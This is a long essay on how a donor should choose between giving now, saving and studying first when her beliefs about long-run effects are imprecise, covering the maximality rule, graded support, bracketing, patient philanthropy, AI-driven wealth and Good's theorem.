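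Two bets show why this is hard. The first pays $15 if it rains tomorrow and costs $10 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. For someone whose probabilities of rain run from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet is worth between −$7.50 and $10 and the second between −$5 and $12.50, so each is incomparable with declining it. The maximality rule lets her decline the first, then decline the second, and gain nothing. Anyone with a single probability would take at least one. Defenders of imprecision can answer that she should compare whole plans, since taking both bets beats declining both under every probability function. That answer works here because the two bets offset each other exactly, which the donor's options rarely do.

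### What a best guess implies for capacity building

On the best-guess view, the donor judges the side effects by their average rather than by how bad they could be. If she treats every value between −3 and +2 as equally likely, the side effects of studying have an expected value of −0.5. Studying first is then better than acting now by 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so she should study first.

On this view, though, a low footprint gets no special weight. Suppose building a movement would do 6 units more good than acting now, before counting side effects worth −2 on average. It still comes out 4 units ahead of acting now, so it beats private study even though its side effects are four times as bad. If another donor's best guess is that AI safety or bednets need the money today, she should spend it.

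Lewis's version supports study more strongly than saving. He calls a probability fragile if further thought is likely to change it, and resilient if not. He takes simple cluelessness to cover effects such as small movements of the body preventing hurricanes. Nobody will ever work out which movements do so, so the donor can ignore these effects. Complex cluelessness concerns questions on which her estimates are fragile, such as whether economic growth is good in the long run. She has some chance of improving her answer, and a better answer would matter far more to the value of bednets than a better estimate of how many deaths they avert.

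Lewis therefore thinks the donor would be wrong to settle the question of growth in a few minutes and then donate, however honest she was about her uncertainty. If she had only a few minutes, or had already spent a thousand years on it, she should act on her best guess. If further study only kept reversing the answer, without end, he would treat the question like the hurricanes and be roughly indifferent. Since an answer about growth would help many other people decide, the donor also has a reason to publish it, and publishing would raise her footprint.

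### Objections to the maximality rule

Lewis also objects that under the maximality rule a single member of the donor's "credal committee" can veto a comparison. Magnus Vinding develops this objection in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which he entered in the competition under the name "unsharp".

Vinding imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes. An agent can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges, across her representor, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the maximality rule, the two options are incomparable, so she may do nothing. A commenter replied that nobody needs impartial reasoning to know that they should prevent torture. That is true, but it doesn't answer Vinding's point that the impartial reasons seem to favour the action too.

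Now suppose she learns a trivial fact that moves the bottom of the range from a nanosecond more torture to a nanosecond less. The action becomes better under every function, so this fact settles the verdict, even though all her earlier evidence that the action might prevent a great deal of torture made no difference to it.

Under any rule that ends in a choice, a trivial fact can sometimes change which option is chosen. With a single probability function, this happens only when the two options are almost equally good, so little depends on the change. In the torture case, a great deal may depend on it.

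Vinding adds that nobody can say exactly where the maximality rule's tipping point lies. Clifton and DiGiovanni both accept that a person's reasons may not fix exact endpoints for her range. If the donor picks exact endpoints anyway, her verdict may depend on which ones she picks. If she leaves them vague, it may be unclear whether her options are comparable.

He thinks the same problem arises in ordinary life. A person who takes safety precautions can't rule out every strange hypothesis on which they backfire, such as one about living in a simulation. If even one function in her representor (the set of probability functions that represents her beliefs) gives such a hypothesis enough weight, she can't justify the precautions by their consequences. If none does, she can justify them by their effects this year. But the range of expected values widens as she considers longer periods, and at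 some point adding one more day leaves her without a clear verdict.

### Measuring degrees of support

Vinding would let one option be better than another to a degree between −1 and 1. He does not claim to have found the right measure, but he offers a simple one for comparing an option with doing nothing:

D(A) = (inf + sup) / (sup − inf)

Here inf and sup are the lowest and highest expected values of A across the representor. When the range includes both positive and negative values, D is the share of the range above zero minus the share below. D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below.

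Project A from the donor's first example was worth 2 under the hopeful function and −1 under the gloomy one, so D = 1/3. A sure bonus of 0.1 raises D to 0.4, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 1. Under the maximality rule, the bonus of 0.1 made no difference.

Studying first was worth 2.3 before side effects. If the side effects range from −3 to +2 compared with doing nothing, its total value ranges from −0.7 to 4.3, and D = 3.6/5 = 0.72. The donor has fairly strong support for studying over doing nothing on Vinding's measure, although the two options are incomparable under the maximality rule.

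The support shrinks as the uncertainty grows. When an option has a sure benefit of d and other effects between −h and h, with h larger than d, D = d/h. For a benefit of 1, D is 0.5 if the other effects could be as large as 2 in either direction, and one billionth if they could be as large as a billion. So D alone does not resolve DiGiovanni's worry about lock-in events. If those events determine how wide the donor's range is, a modest benefit leaves D very close to zero, and Vinding accepts that it may then be impossible to tell which option is better.

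D is also unsuitable for ranking several options. An option worth between 0.001 and 0.002 scores 1, while an option worth between −0.001 and a trillion scores slightly less. Vinding therefore adds a measure for comparing two options directly:

CD(A, B) = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If one option is better under every function, the donor fully prefers it. Otherwise, she uses this formula. Suppose A is worth between −1 and 100, B is worth between −100 and 1, and the functions disagree about which is better. The midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5 and each half-width is 50.5, so CD = 99/101, or about 0.98.

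For studying first against acting now, the result depends on what side effects acting now has. Acting now was worth 1 before side effects.

| Side effects of acting now | Range for studying first | Range for acting now | Degree to which studying is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.7 to 4.3 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Same as those of studying under every function | −0.7 to 4.3 | −2 to 3 | 1 |
| Worst where those of studying are best, and best where they are worst | −0.7 to 4.3 | −2 to 3 | 0.26 |

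The ranges in the last two rows are identical. In the middle row, studying is better under every function, so the donor fully prefers it without using the formula. But if she added one function under which acting now was slightly better, and both values fell inside the existing ranges, her degree of preference for studying would drop from 1 to 0.26. Vinding objected to this kind of jump. He mentions that she could drop the special treatment of unanimity and always use the formula. Studying would then score 0.26 in the middle row too, even though it is better by 1.3 under every function.

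Vinding argues that any point other than the midpoint would build in optimism or pessimism. The midpoint also minimises the largest possible error, but it makes the measure very sensitive to outliers. If nine functions put the value of a project at 10 and a tenth puts it at −1,000, D = −990/1,010, or about −0.98. Under the maximality rule, the tenth function would only block a verdict in favour of the project, but on Vinding's measure it produces a strong verdict against the project. He suggests that a better measure might account for which functions have more support, and leaves that for later research.

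### Wagering on the best-supported strategies

Vinding advises altruists to bet on the best-supported strategies in proportion to their support, and to revise their bets as they learn. He compares strategies instead of single acts because many steps in the same direction can add up to a difference large enough to detect. Altruists can do this without ranking everything, as long as some strategies look better than others.

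One of his leading candidates is research that improves these comparisons. It could change what altruists believe, how they represent unawareness, which interventions they consider and which decision rule they use. Many of the research questions are new and neglected, AI systems may help to answer them, and answering them early can inform more decisions. His other leading candidate is flexible resources, mainly money and capable people. These can support the research, which in turn helps people use resources well.

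Vinding ranks research and saving highly because neither depends on the future going one particular way. A new discovery may ruin the case for a specific policy, but research is meant to find such discoveries, and savings are meant to fund a response to them. He concludes that unawareness counts in favour of building capacity. He adds that past discoveries have seldom reversed the case for research and saving, and that altruists' values are fairly stable.

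This reasoning is persuasive about the intended effects of research and saving, but it does not answer DiGiovanni's worry about their off-target effects on lock-in events. Vinding agrees that these effects may be large and highly uncertain, but sees no reason why they should rule out a comparison rather than only weaken it.

Vinding calls his two strategies relatively low-footprint and is more hesitant about high-footprint ones. But attracting and training people seems closer to building a movement than to saving $10,000, so his argument fits the donor's private study and saving better than it fits recruitment.

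He also argues that someone who gives equal weight to the maximality rule and a graded view can follow the graded view. The maximality rule permits any option that no alternative beats under every function, so she may choose the best-supported of these. But the rule also permits other ways of choosing. Γ-maximin, for example, picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. If she used it, she would do nothing, because studying could be worth −0.7 and doing nothing is worth 0.

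### A background that reverses the ranking

Clifton objected that Vinding's two-option measure violates independence, the principle that adding the same thing to both options should not change which is better. Vinding replied with an example of how the reversal happens, in which A and B are the options and Z is a background that neither affects.

| Function | A | B | Z | A with Z | B with Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
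| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Range | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 | | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 |

Without Z, the midpoints are 0 for A and −1 for B, so CD = 1/2 in favour of A. Adding Z swaps the midpoints, so CD = 1/2 in favour of B. The difference between A and B under each function stays the same, because Z changes only which functions give the highest and lowest values.

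Vinding notes that such reversals can occur only where the maximality rule gives no ranking. He also thinks it is debatable whether the background should be irrelevant, because the donor is comparing her expectations about total outcomes, and the background can affect those expectations differently. But if Z is the welfare of a civilisation in another galaxy, the donor would have to estimate how well its members are doing before deciding whether to save $10,000. This is a serious defect in a measure meant to help people who know little about the universe, though other graded measures may not share it.

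Clifton suggested taking the midpoint of the differences instead. In Vinding's example, A minus B ranges from −1 to 1 with or without Z, so the midpoint stays at 0. But as Clifton acknowledged, this measure can produce cycles. Suppose the donor has three functions.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Save | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

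Studying minus saving gives 3, −1 and −2, saving minus doing nothing gives −2, 3 and −1, and doing nothing minus studying gives −1, −2 and 3. The midpoint is 0.5 in each case, so she should prefer studying to saving, saving to doing nothing, and doing nothing to studying. Clifton is not sure that graded preferences have to avoid cycles, but this cycle doesn't help a donor who has to pick one of the three.

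### Where the degrees come from

Mogensen praised Vinding's objections to the maximality rule but was unsure how to understand the alternative. Whether the donor should prefer A to B seems to have a yes-or-no answer. Logins, in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*, raises a similar doubt about beliefs. He argues that a notion can come in degrees only if it depends on context in a way that normative notions don't seem to, and that philosophers should give up the idea of graded justification. Vinding can avoid some of this difficulty by giving the degrees a practical role. He suggests that they guide how much to stake on an option and how urgently to study it.

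A commenter on Vinding's essay asked what the degrees could measure. The commenter argued that a person building a representor discards any probability function that is less plausible than another available one, and keeps several only because she cannot rank them. If so, none of the remaining functions is an outlier or deserves less weight, and it doesn't matter that most of them favour an option. Vinding replied that people can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if this ability stopped at a sharp line between the two. The commenter answered that a vague boundary shows only that it is sometimes unsettled whether one function is more plausible than another.

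The commenter is right that a bare set of functions contains no weights. Vinding can add them, and Lewis thinks people usually have some sense of which functions are more reasonable. But a donor who can weight her functions can also average them, which brings her close to the single best guess that Vinding wanted to avoid requiring. If she can't weight them, she needs some other reason to use the midpoint, which gives the two endpoints equal influence.

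DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the objections to the maximality rule, but doubts that degrees would help. The sign of D depends on which endpoint is further from zero, and when he weighs the reasons for and against an option, he sees no reason to think either one is. If the donor can say only that the lower endpoint is between −10 and −1 and the upper one between 1 and 10, D could be anything from −0.82 to 0.82. For the option of studying first, lowering the worst side effect from −3 to −7 reduces D from 0.72 to −0.04.

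Vinding grants that some comparisons will be too vague to settle, but expects far fewer of them than under the maximality rule. A small improvement always raises the degree a little, even when the degree remains vague. He also thinks the arguments for building capacity are stronger than those against it. He suggests comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that seems worst, since that difference should be easier to see. This might show that some comparisons are possible, but the donor is choosing between studying, saving and bednets, none of which is plausibly the worst strategy.

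Neither side conceded the main point. DiGiovanni still thinks that severe coarseness makes the degrees too vague to use, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims otherwise about a particular pair of options. Clifton called the boundaries of people's representors "hopelessly fuzzy", though the essay led him to consider looking for cases where some graded rule would give a verdict. Vinding's objections show that there can be reasons for choosing an option even without unanimity, but he has not shown that the donor's reasons for saving are clear enough to give D a definite sign.

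### Ruling out an option by tossing a coin

In his winning essay, Thornley compares some options without using precise probabilities or degrees. He calls an option nowhere-optimal if it is not the best under any probability function in the representor. Under standard assumptions, some random choice among the other options has a higher expected value than a nowhere-optimal option under every function, so even someone who insists on unanimity among the functions can prefer the random choice.

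Suppose one project is worth 10 under the donor's hopeful function and −8 under her gloomy one. A second project has these values reversed, and keeping the money is worth 0.5 under both functions. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the projects is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 under each function. The donor can therefore prefer the coin toss to keeping her money, although neither project is better than keeping it under both functions.

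An option that is merely acceptable on every view is vulnerable to this argument, and quiet saving may be one. Studying does better if it is worth 2.3 under both functions, because no mixture of the two projects is worth more than 1 under both. It would then also be the best option under a function halfway between the hopeful and gloomy ones, where each project is worth 1. Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one function, and studying would qualify.

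Clifton found the argument neat but doubted that people could identify such options in practice, or that imprecise probabilities commit anyone to preferring a coin toss. He also thought being best under one probability function is very weak support for an option. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

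## The case for helping now instead of saving

A donor who uses a best guess or a graded comparison still ranks her options by their total consequences. If she doubts that either method works, she can stop trying to judge the total. Bednets will protect children this year, whatever their effects on later centuries, and that may be reason enough to buy them. She may also give now because saved money can be lost or diverted, or its best uses can disappear, before anyone spends it.

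### Choosing by the effects she can weigh

Most people think a charity that distributes bednets is better than one that grants wishes to sick children, even if nobody can compare their effects over all of history. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn this intuition into an exact theory. DiGiovanni, the main critic of saving, is one of the four co-authors, so he has also helped develop an answer to the paralysis that could follow from his argument.

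Their example has three beneficiaries.

| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future generations if resources run out | Future generations if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| A wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the gift has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. Bednets increase the population, which could put that probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so their expected value is between −60 and 15. That range includes 6, so the two gifts are incomparable under the maximality rule. Counting only the two children, bednets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1. Including future generations makes the donor clueless, so under bracketing she leaves them out and buys the bednets.

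Clifton (2025) explains the reasoning in a forum essay also called *Bracketing Cluelessness*. The two children give the donor a reason to buy bednets, and he doesn't think cluelessness about everyone else cancels it. He presents bracketing as a rival view of what an impartial altruist ought to do, not as a rule of thumb for increasing total welfare, and he says he isn't fully sold on it.

In the simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers the beneficiaries one at a time and drops anyone for whom she can't say which option is better. This method has a flaw. Suppose she is choosing between A and B and has no idea how likely some event is.

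| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

Option B produces 20 units of good and option A only 11, whatever happens. But the donor can't say which option is better for Ben, or which is better for Cara, so she leaves both people out of her decision and picks A because it is better for Ann.

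Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. The donor looks for every group of beneficiaries whose total she can compare between the options and which she can't enlarge without becoming clueless. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one. Here the largest group contains all three people, so B ranks higher. In the bednets example, the largest group contains the two children.

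The top-down version can still rank options in a circle, because the donor may leave out different people in different comparisons. In this example from the paper, she again knows nothing about the event's probability.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

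When she compares A with B, or B with C, she is clueless about the second person, so she decides by what happens to the first person and ranks A above B and B above C. But C is better than A for the second person by at least 8, so C beats A. Kollin and colleagues reply that some choice rules work even with circular rankings, and that a donor who compares whole plans will never trade an outcome for one that is plainly worse. This still leaves her without a favourite among the three options.

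### Persons, places and the size of a region

The donor's verdict also depends on what she counts as a beneficiary. Persons seem the natural choice, but her gift can affect who is born by slightly changing when people conceive. Consider all the happy people who will exist only if she buys bednets, and all those who will exist only if she grants the wish. She isn't clueless about either group, but the first gives her reason to buy bednets and the second gives her reason to grant the wish. Each belongs to some largest comparable group, so bracketing by persons gives no verdict.

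Clifton thinks she has a better chance of getting one if she divides the world into small regions of space and time, such as one village in one year. A region in the year 3000 might contain a happy person if she buys bednets and a different happy person if she doesn't, and she can't tell which is more likely. She is therefore clueless about that region and leaves it out, but she keeps the village where the child sleeps under the net.

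Clifton admits that regions don't seem to matter morally, except for who lives in them. He points out that philosophers who compare infinitely large worlds face a similar choice, and that some have also settled on regions. This is some comfort to a theorist, but the donor still has to let her choice depend on a division she has no moral reason to adopt.

She also has to decide how large the regions are. Suppose the net does 10 units of good for the child, while its effects on population and politics elsewhere this century are worth between −30 and +20. If each region is a village in one year, the effect on the child's village counts in favour of the net. If each region is a whole century, the net's total value this century is between −20 and +30, so the donor is clueless about this century and brackets out the child along with everything else in it. Kollin and colleagues ask for a "sufficiently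 fine" division, which avoids this particular result, but they don't explain why a finer division is more correct. Dividing effects by their causes instead has the same problem, since people can group causes in many ways.

Even with the division settled, near-term effects can conflict. Clifton's example is a campaign against eating meat, which spares farmed animals but may leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may be bad on balance. If the donor can assess the effects on each group separately but not on both together, the effect on farmed animals is a reason to support the campaign and the effect on wild animals is a reason to oppose it.

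A commenter on his essay made a similar calculation about stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and estimated the benefit at 0.136 years of healthy life per kilogram of shrimp. But if the extra cost led people to replace more than 0.04 per cent of that shrimp with farmed fish, the effects on ants, mites and worms in the soil would be larger than the benefit to the shrimp. Although the estimate relies on a debatable way of weighing animals by their neurons, it shows how little it may take to make a clear near-term benefit unclear.

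### What bracketing implies for saving

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours neartermism, the view that altruists should focus on the more immediate effects of their actions, because people are usually more clueless about the far future. Neartermism need not favour bednets, however. One reader of Clifton's essay objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive the nets, so work on AI safety could also protect them. A reply asked for a specific project that lowers this risk in expectation, and for evidence that it helps people and animals alive in the near future more than other projects would.

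Bracketing does not always count against saving. The donor might save to buy more bednets in twenty years, which is still fairly near. For example, giving now might do 10 units of good in one village, while saving does good in another village later, and she is clueless about the far future either way.

| Good done by saving | What she can compare | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 15 units | Both villages together | Save |
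| 5 to 8 units | Both villages together | Give now |
| 5 to 14 units | Each village, but not both together | None |

In the bottom row, the effects on the first village favour giving and those on the second favour saving, so bracketing gives her no more guidance than the maximality rule does. It lets her ignore effects in the year 3000, but she still needs to know how much good her savings will do in twenty years.

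Saving is harder to justify when the plan for the money is vague. If her successors might spend it in any of a thousand villages, the expected benefit to each is only 0.01 units. Side effects between −1 and +1 would then make her clueless about each village considered alone. She could still count the total benefit of 10, but only if she had reason to think that the side effects roughly cancelled out across the villages. Saving for an unknown opportunity to influence the far future, as Christiano recommended, is the hardest to justify.

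For now, bracketing is a stronger argument for funding bednets instead of saving than for funding them instead of private study. Kollin and colleagues suspect that their rule for a sequence of choices won't always recommend gathering information that would let the donor compare more effects later, even when gathering it seems obviously right. Clifton considers this problem unsolved.

### The arithmetic of patience

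Waiting appeals most to donors who care as much about people a century from now as about people today, and many funders don't. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, only the impatient donors spend early on, and only the patient ones spend later. Impatient donors gain from moving first, presumably because they can spend all their money and rely on patient donors to pay for the later years.

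A patient donor does better in this model than she would if she had to act impatiently. The ratio between the two results typically grows without limit as her share of the initial money approaches zero. Someone with $10,000 in a world of impatient billionaires might therefore gain proportionally more from patience than a billionaire would.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their profits, examined this strategy in *Investing to Give*. It then started a fund with $1 million from early supporters, as it explained in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. The fund invests by default, possibly for centuries, until its managers find an unusually good chance to protect or improve the long-term future. Trammell thinks the benefits of waiting outweigh the risks of financial loss and changing values, according to the summary of a podcast interview, *How becoming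 a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

Whether they do depends on a few rates. Let r be the yearly return after inflation, l the yearly chance that the money is lost to the cause, and c the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good. After n years, the good that saving does, as a multiple of the good from giving now, is on average:

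Expected multiple = ((1 + r) × (1 − l) / (1 + c))ⁿ

At 5 per cent a year, a sum grows to 2.65 times its original size in 20 years, before any losses or costs.

| Yearly chance of loss | Multiple if costs stay the same | Multiple if costs rise 2% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.65 | 1.79 |
| 3% | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| 4.76% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

If costs stay the same, the donor breaks even when the yearly chance of loss is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent. The break-even rate is the same for any number of years, and if the chance of loss is higher, waiting longer makes the result worse. If costs rise by 2 per cent a year, the break-even rate drops to about 2.9 per cent.

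Saving is also riskier than an average multiple of 1.44 suggests. With a 3 per cent yearly chance of loss, she has a 54 per cent chance of having 2.65 times her money after 20 years and a 46 per cent chance of having nothing. Loss here includes theft, seizure and successors who spend the money on other aims. If whoever ends up with the money uses it to do harm, the result is worse than a total loss.

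The chance to learn more before giving is a reason to save. With an 8 per cent yearly chance of loss, ten years of saving gives a multiple of 0.71. If the charity the donor finds by then is three times as good, as Christiano thought possible, the multiple becomes 2.1 and saving is clearly better. A few percentage points of yearly loss therefore matter a great deal if she learns nothing, but less the more she learns.

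Advocates of patience have better data on investment returns than on the price of doing good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* cites long-run figures on stock returns and poverty, but acknowledges that no simple model or finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, so c is close to a guess for a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks why the donor should do the investing. A donor could give $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, and they could put it into an index fund themselves. At 7 per cent a year, it would grow to about $8.7 trillion in a century. If they would rather spend it now, a donor who waits is overruling them. This seems a good argument about cash for people alive today. It is weaker for money meant for people not yet born,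 who can't say when they would like it, and for public goods such as protection from pandemics, which few recipients would buy alone.

### Opportunities that expire

The formula holds only if there will still be a comparable project to fund later. If a project has a 5 per cent chance each year of disappearing with nothing to replace it, adding this to the 3 per cent chance of losing the money cuts the 20-year multiple from 1.44 to 0.52.

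Some problems can still be fixed later, possibly for less money. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) suggested that AI might cut the cost of fixing some problems from $10 billion today to $5 billion in ten years. In that time, a $10 billion fund growing at 5 per cent a year would reach $16.3 billion, enough to fix more than three such problems instead of one. But people would have to live with the problem in the meantime, and the column's point was that philanthropists should work out which problems are irreversible. A lock-in event is irreversible by definition, and so is a child's death from malaria, although other children will need nets later.

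Because some opportunities expire, there is also reason to keep some money available for new ones. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes windows for action as opening and closing quickly, and stresses readiness. A fund that can pay out within weeks is more useful for such opportunities than one that by default waits decades.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

The hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive today have exceptional influence over the long-run future. MacAskill argued against a strong version of it in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). If civilisation lasts a million years, there will be 10,000 centuries, so a century picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. To raise the odds that ours is the one to about even, we would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it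 were false. He added that people's ability to shape the future has tended to grow with their knowledge, which suggests passing resources on to later generations.

But early centuries like ours deserve more than an equal share of the probability of being the most influential, because if a lock-in event ever happens, only people who live before it can influence the outcome. The donor also only needs to know whether money will do more now than in the particular years she could save it for, not whether this century is the most influential of all.

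MacAskill has since moved towards the view that a decisive period may be near. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he had really changed his view on AI timelines and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They expect decisions that are hard to reverse to come in quick succession, and don't think people can leave all of them to future AI systems.

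How the donor should spend depends on more than whether the date is near. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each timeline from how much a given effort would achieve in it. For example, if she gives a short timeline a probability of 0.2 and thinks her money would do twice as much good there, it contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the value of her plan. A longer timeline with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should plan mainly for that one.

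Donors disagree about whether the prospect of advanced AI is a reason to give now or to save. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a donor wrote in early 2025 that he was giving heavily to global health while he still could, because he expected superintelligence either to end in disaster or to leave nobody needing his help by 2040. A commenter replied that AI might replace most human labour and leave people dependent on the capital they already had. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues this at length. On that view, money saved today could help poor people more in 2040 than it would now, if its owners still want to give it to them.

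Another donor's model of this uncertainty, in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, assumes that money stops mattering after a "singularity", when AI transforms the world, and that a donor wants to give equal amounts each year until then. If she gives away a tenth of her starting wealth each year and the singularity comes after five years, half her money is wasted. If she gives a fifth each year and it comes after ten, she has nothing left for the last five years. The model is a sensible way to spread the risk, but its result depends on the assumption that money becomes useless, which the two sides dispute.

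### New money from AI

Since late 2025, wealth from AI has changed donors' plans at least as much as forecasts about AI itself have. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that he normally gave half his income but was considering drawing on his savings to give more. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic share the outlook of effective altruism, and a sale of shares to the public could soon let them give billions. Kaufman therefore expected donations to do much more good in the next few months than in a few years. He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, or that its employees might want to fund different things.

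The sums have grown since then. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, Fore (2026) reported in January (*Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* put potential new giving from OpenAI and Anthropic wealth at about $37 billion a year, assuming donors spend 10 per cent annually. If valuations doubled and donors spent 15 per cent, the figure would be around $100 billion. These figures are spending targets, and according to the essay, actual giving could be much lower.

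*Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* withdraws its author's earlier suggestion to save money and donate later, because new funding will soon saturate many of the good opportunities. Instead, it encourages readers to found organisations that could use the money.

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued instead that large donors should do most of their spending during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI's own research. They thought investments might return 10 to 100 times the original sum before then. AI workers could also remove the shortage of skilled staff that now stops charities from growing quickly, and donors who adapted faster than governments might find extraordinary bargains.

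*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends that a large donor give 30 to 50 per cent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas MacAskill had estimated in a draft that such a donor might give 5 per cent. It assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all philanthropic funding. Someone with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, she will have $10 billion. But the future donors already own AI shares too, so the $100 billion a year they would have given will have become $1 trillion, and her share will be about 1 per cent.

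The tenfold return makes no difference in this example because everyone earns it. Her share falls by a factor of about 50 because $100 billion a year of new money joins a pool of $2 billion. If nine-tenths of the new money went to causes she doesn't support, her share would fall by a factor of 6. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) had already considered what happens when interest rates and the cost of doing good move together. AI shares may be a severe case because they pay best in the futures where other donors have the most to spend.

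The same reply argues that early gifts have benefits beyond their immediate results, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice at giving away large sums. MacAskill largely agrees about spending that makes later giving more effective, and says such spending will often look like the best option. He also worries that his argument could fail if charities can only learn to spend well by trying things in the real world, one after another, however much AI labour they have.

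The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the discussion of the reply, thinks that by the time saved money is spent, humanity will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding. A commenter suggested that MacAskill disagrees because he expects futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in value, so a donor could still do a great deal after the danger of extinction had passed. Comparing investment returns can't settle this disagreement. The donor would also face her original problem again, because she would need to know which of those surviving futures are better and how to bring them about.

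According to the podcast's summary, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, such as someone with $10,000. That seems to conflict with Trammell's result that the proportional gain from waiting is largest for a donor with a tiny share of the money. The two are consistent if the important difference is what money can buy today. A billionaire soon runs out of excellent projects to fund, while someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best one available. Trammell's small donor also gains from waiting because other people neglect the later years, which is hardly true if people with AI fortunes are about to give large sums in those years.

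### Facts that would change the answer

One calculation can combine the two views about AI. Suppose a decisive period begins in five years and the donor's savings grow by 15 per cent a year until then, which doubles her money. Better tools and knowledge triple what each dollar can achieve, but new donors fund the best projects first, which reduces that figure to a fifth. Saving then achieves 2 × 3 / 5 = 1.2 times as much as giving now. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the important decisions are made before she can act, the multiple falls to 0.96 and she should give now.

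All these inputs are invented, and small changes to any of them reverse the answer, but they do show what evidence to look for. Records of where Anthropic and OpenAI donors send their money would show how much of it competes with hers. Charities that replace staff with AI systems will find out whether each dollar buys three times as much useful work, or whether they still have to wait for trials, permits and trust. Researchers could also compare organisations funded early with ones that received large sums all at once. If the early ones spend later money much better, that is a reason to give now, even for a donor who expects the decisive period to last for decades.

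A donor who had saved for future tools would benefit if they arrived two years before governments and companies make irreversible decisions about AI, but not if they arrived two years after, so the order of these events matters more than their dates. Forecasters can make and score predictions about much of this within a few years, but they can't score whether the donor's influence over those decisions would make the far future better.

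## Does learning help when beliefs are imprecise?

Forecasters can't score the donor's influence on the far future, but she could still study it before she gives. Advising her to do so assumes that people choose better when they know more. This is a theorem for anyone with a single probability function, but it can fail for someone whose beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions (a representor), even when the evidence is true, relevant and free. Advocates of building capacity and their critics first disagree about this assumption, before they consider side effects.

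### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. The donor's study of the intervention worth +10 or −8 is an example.

Let f(a, e) be the probability of result e times the expected value of action a given that result. Then:

Σ over e of [max over a of f(a, e)] ≥ max over a of [Σ over e of f(a, e)]

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that learns first can pick the best action for each result.

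Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) illustrates this with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. You can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If you bet without knowing the urn, your expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you learn which urn it is first, you bet only when it is the black one, and your expected value rises to 1.5.

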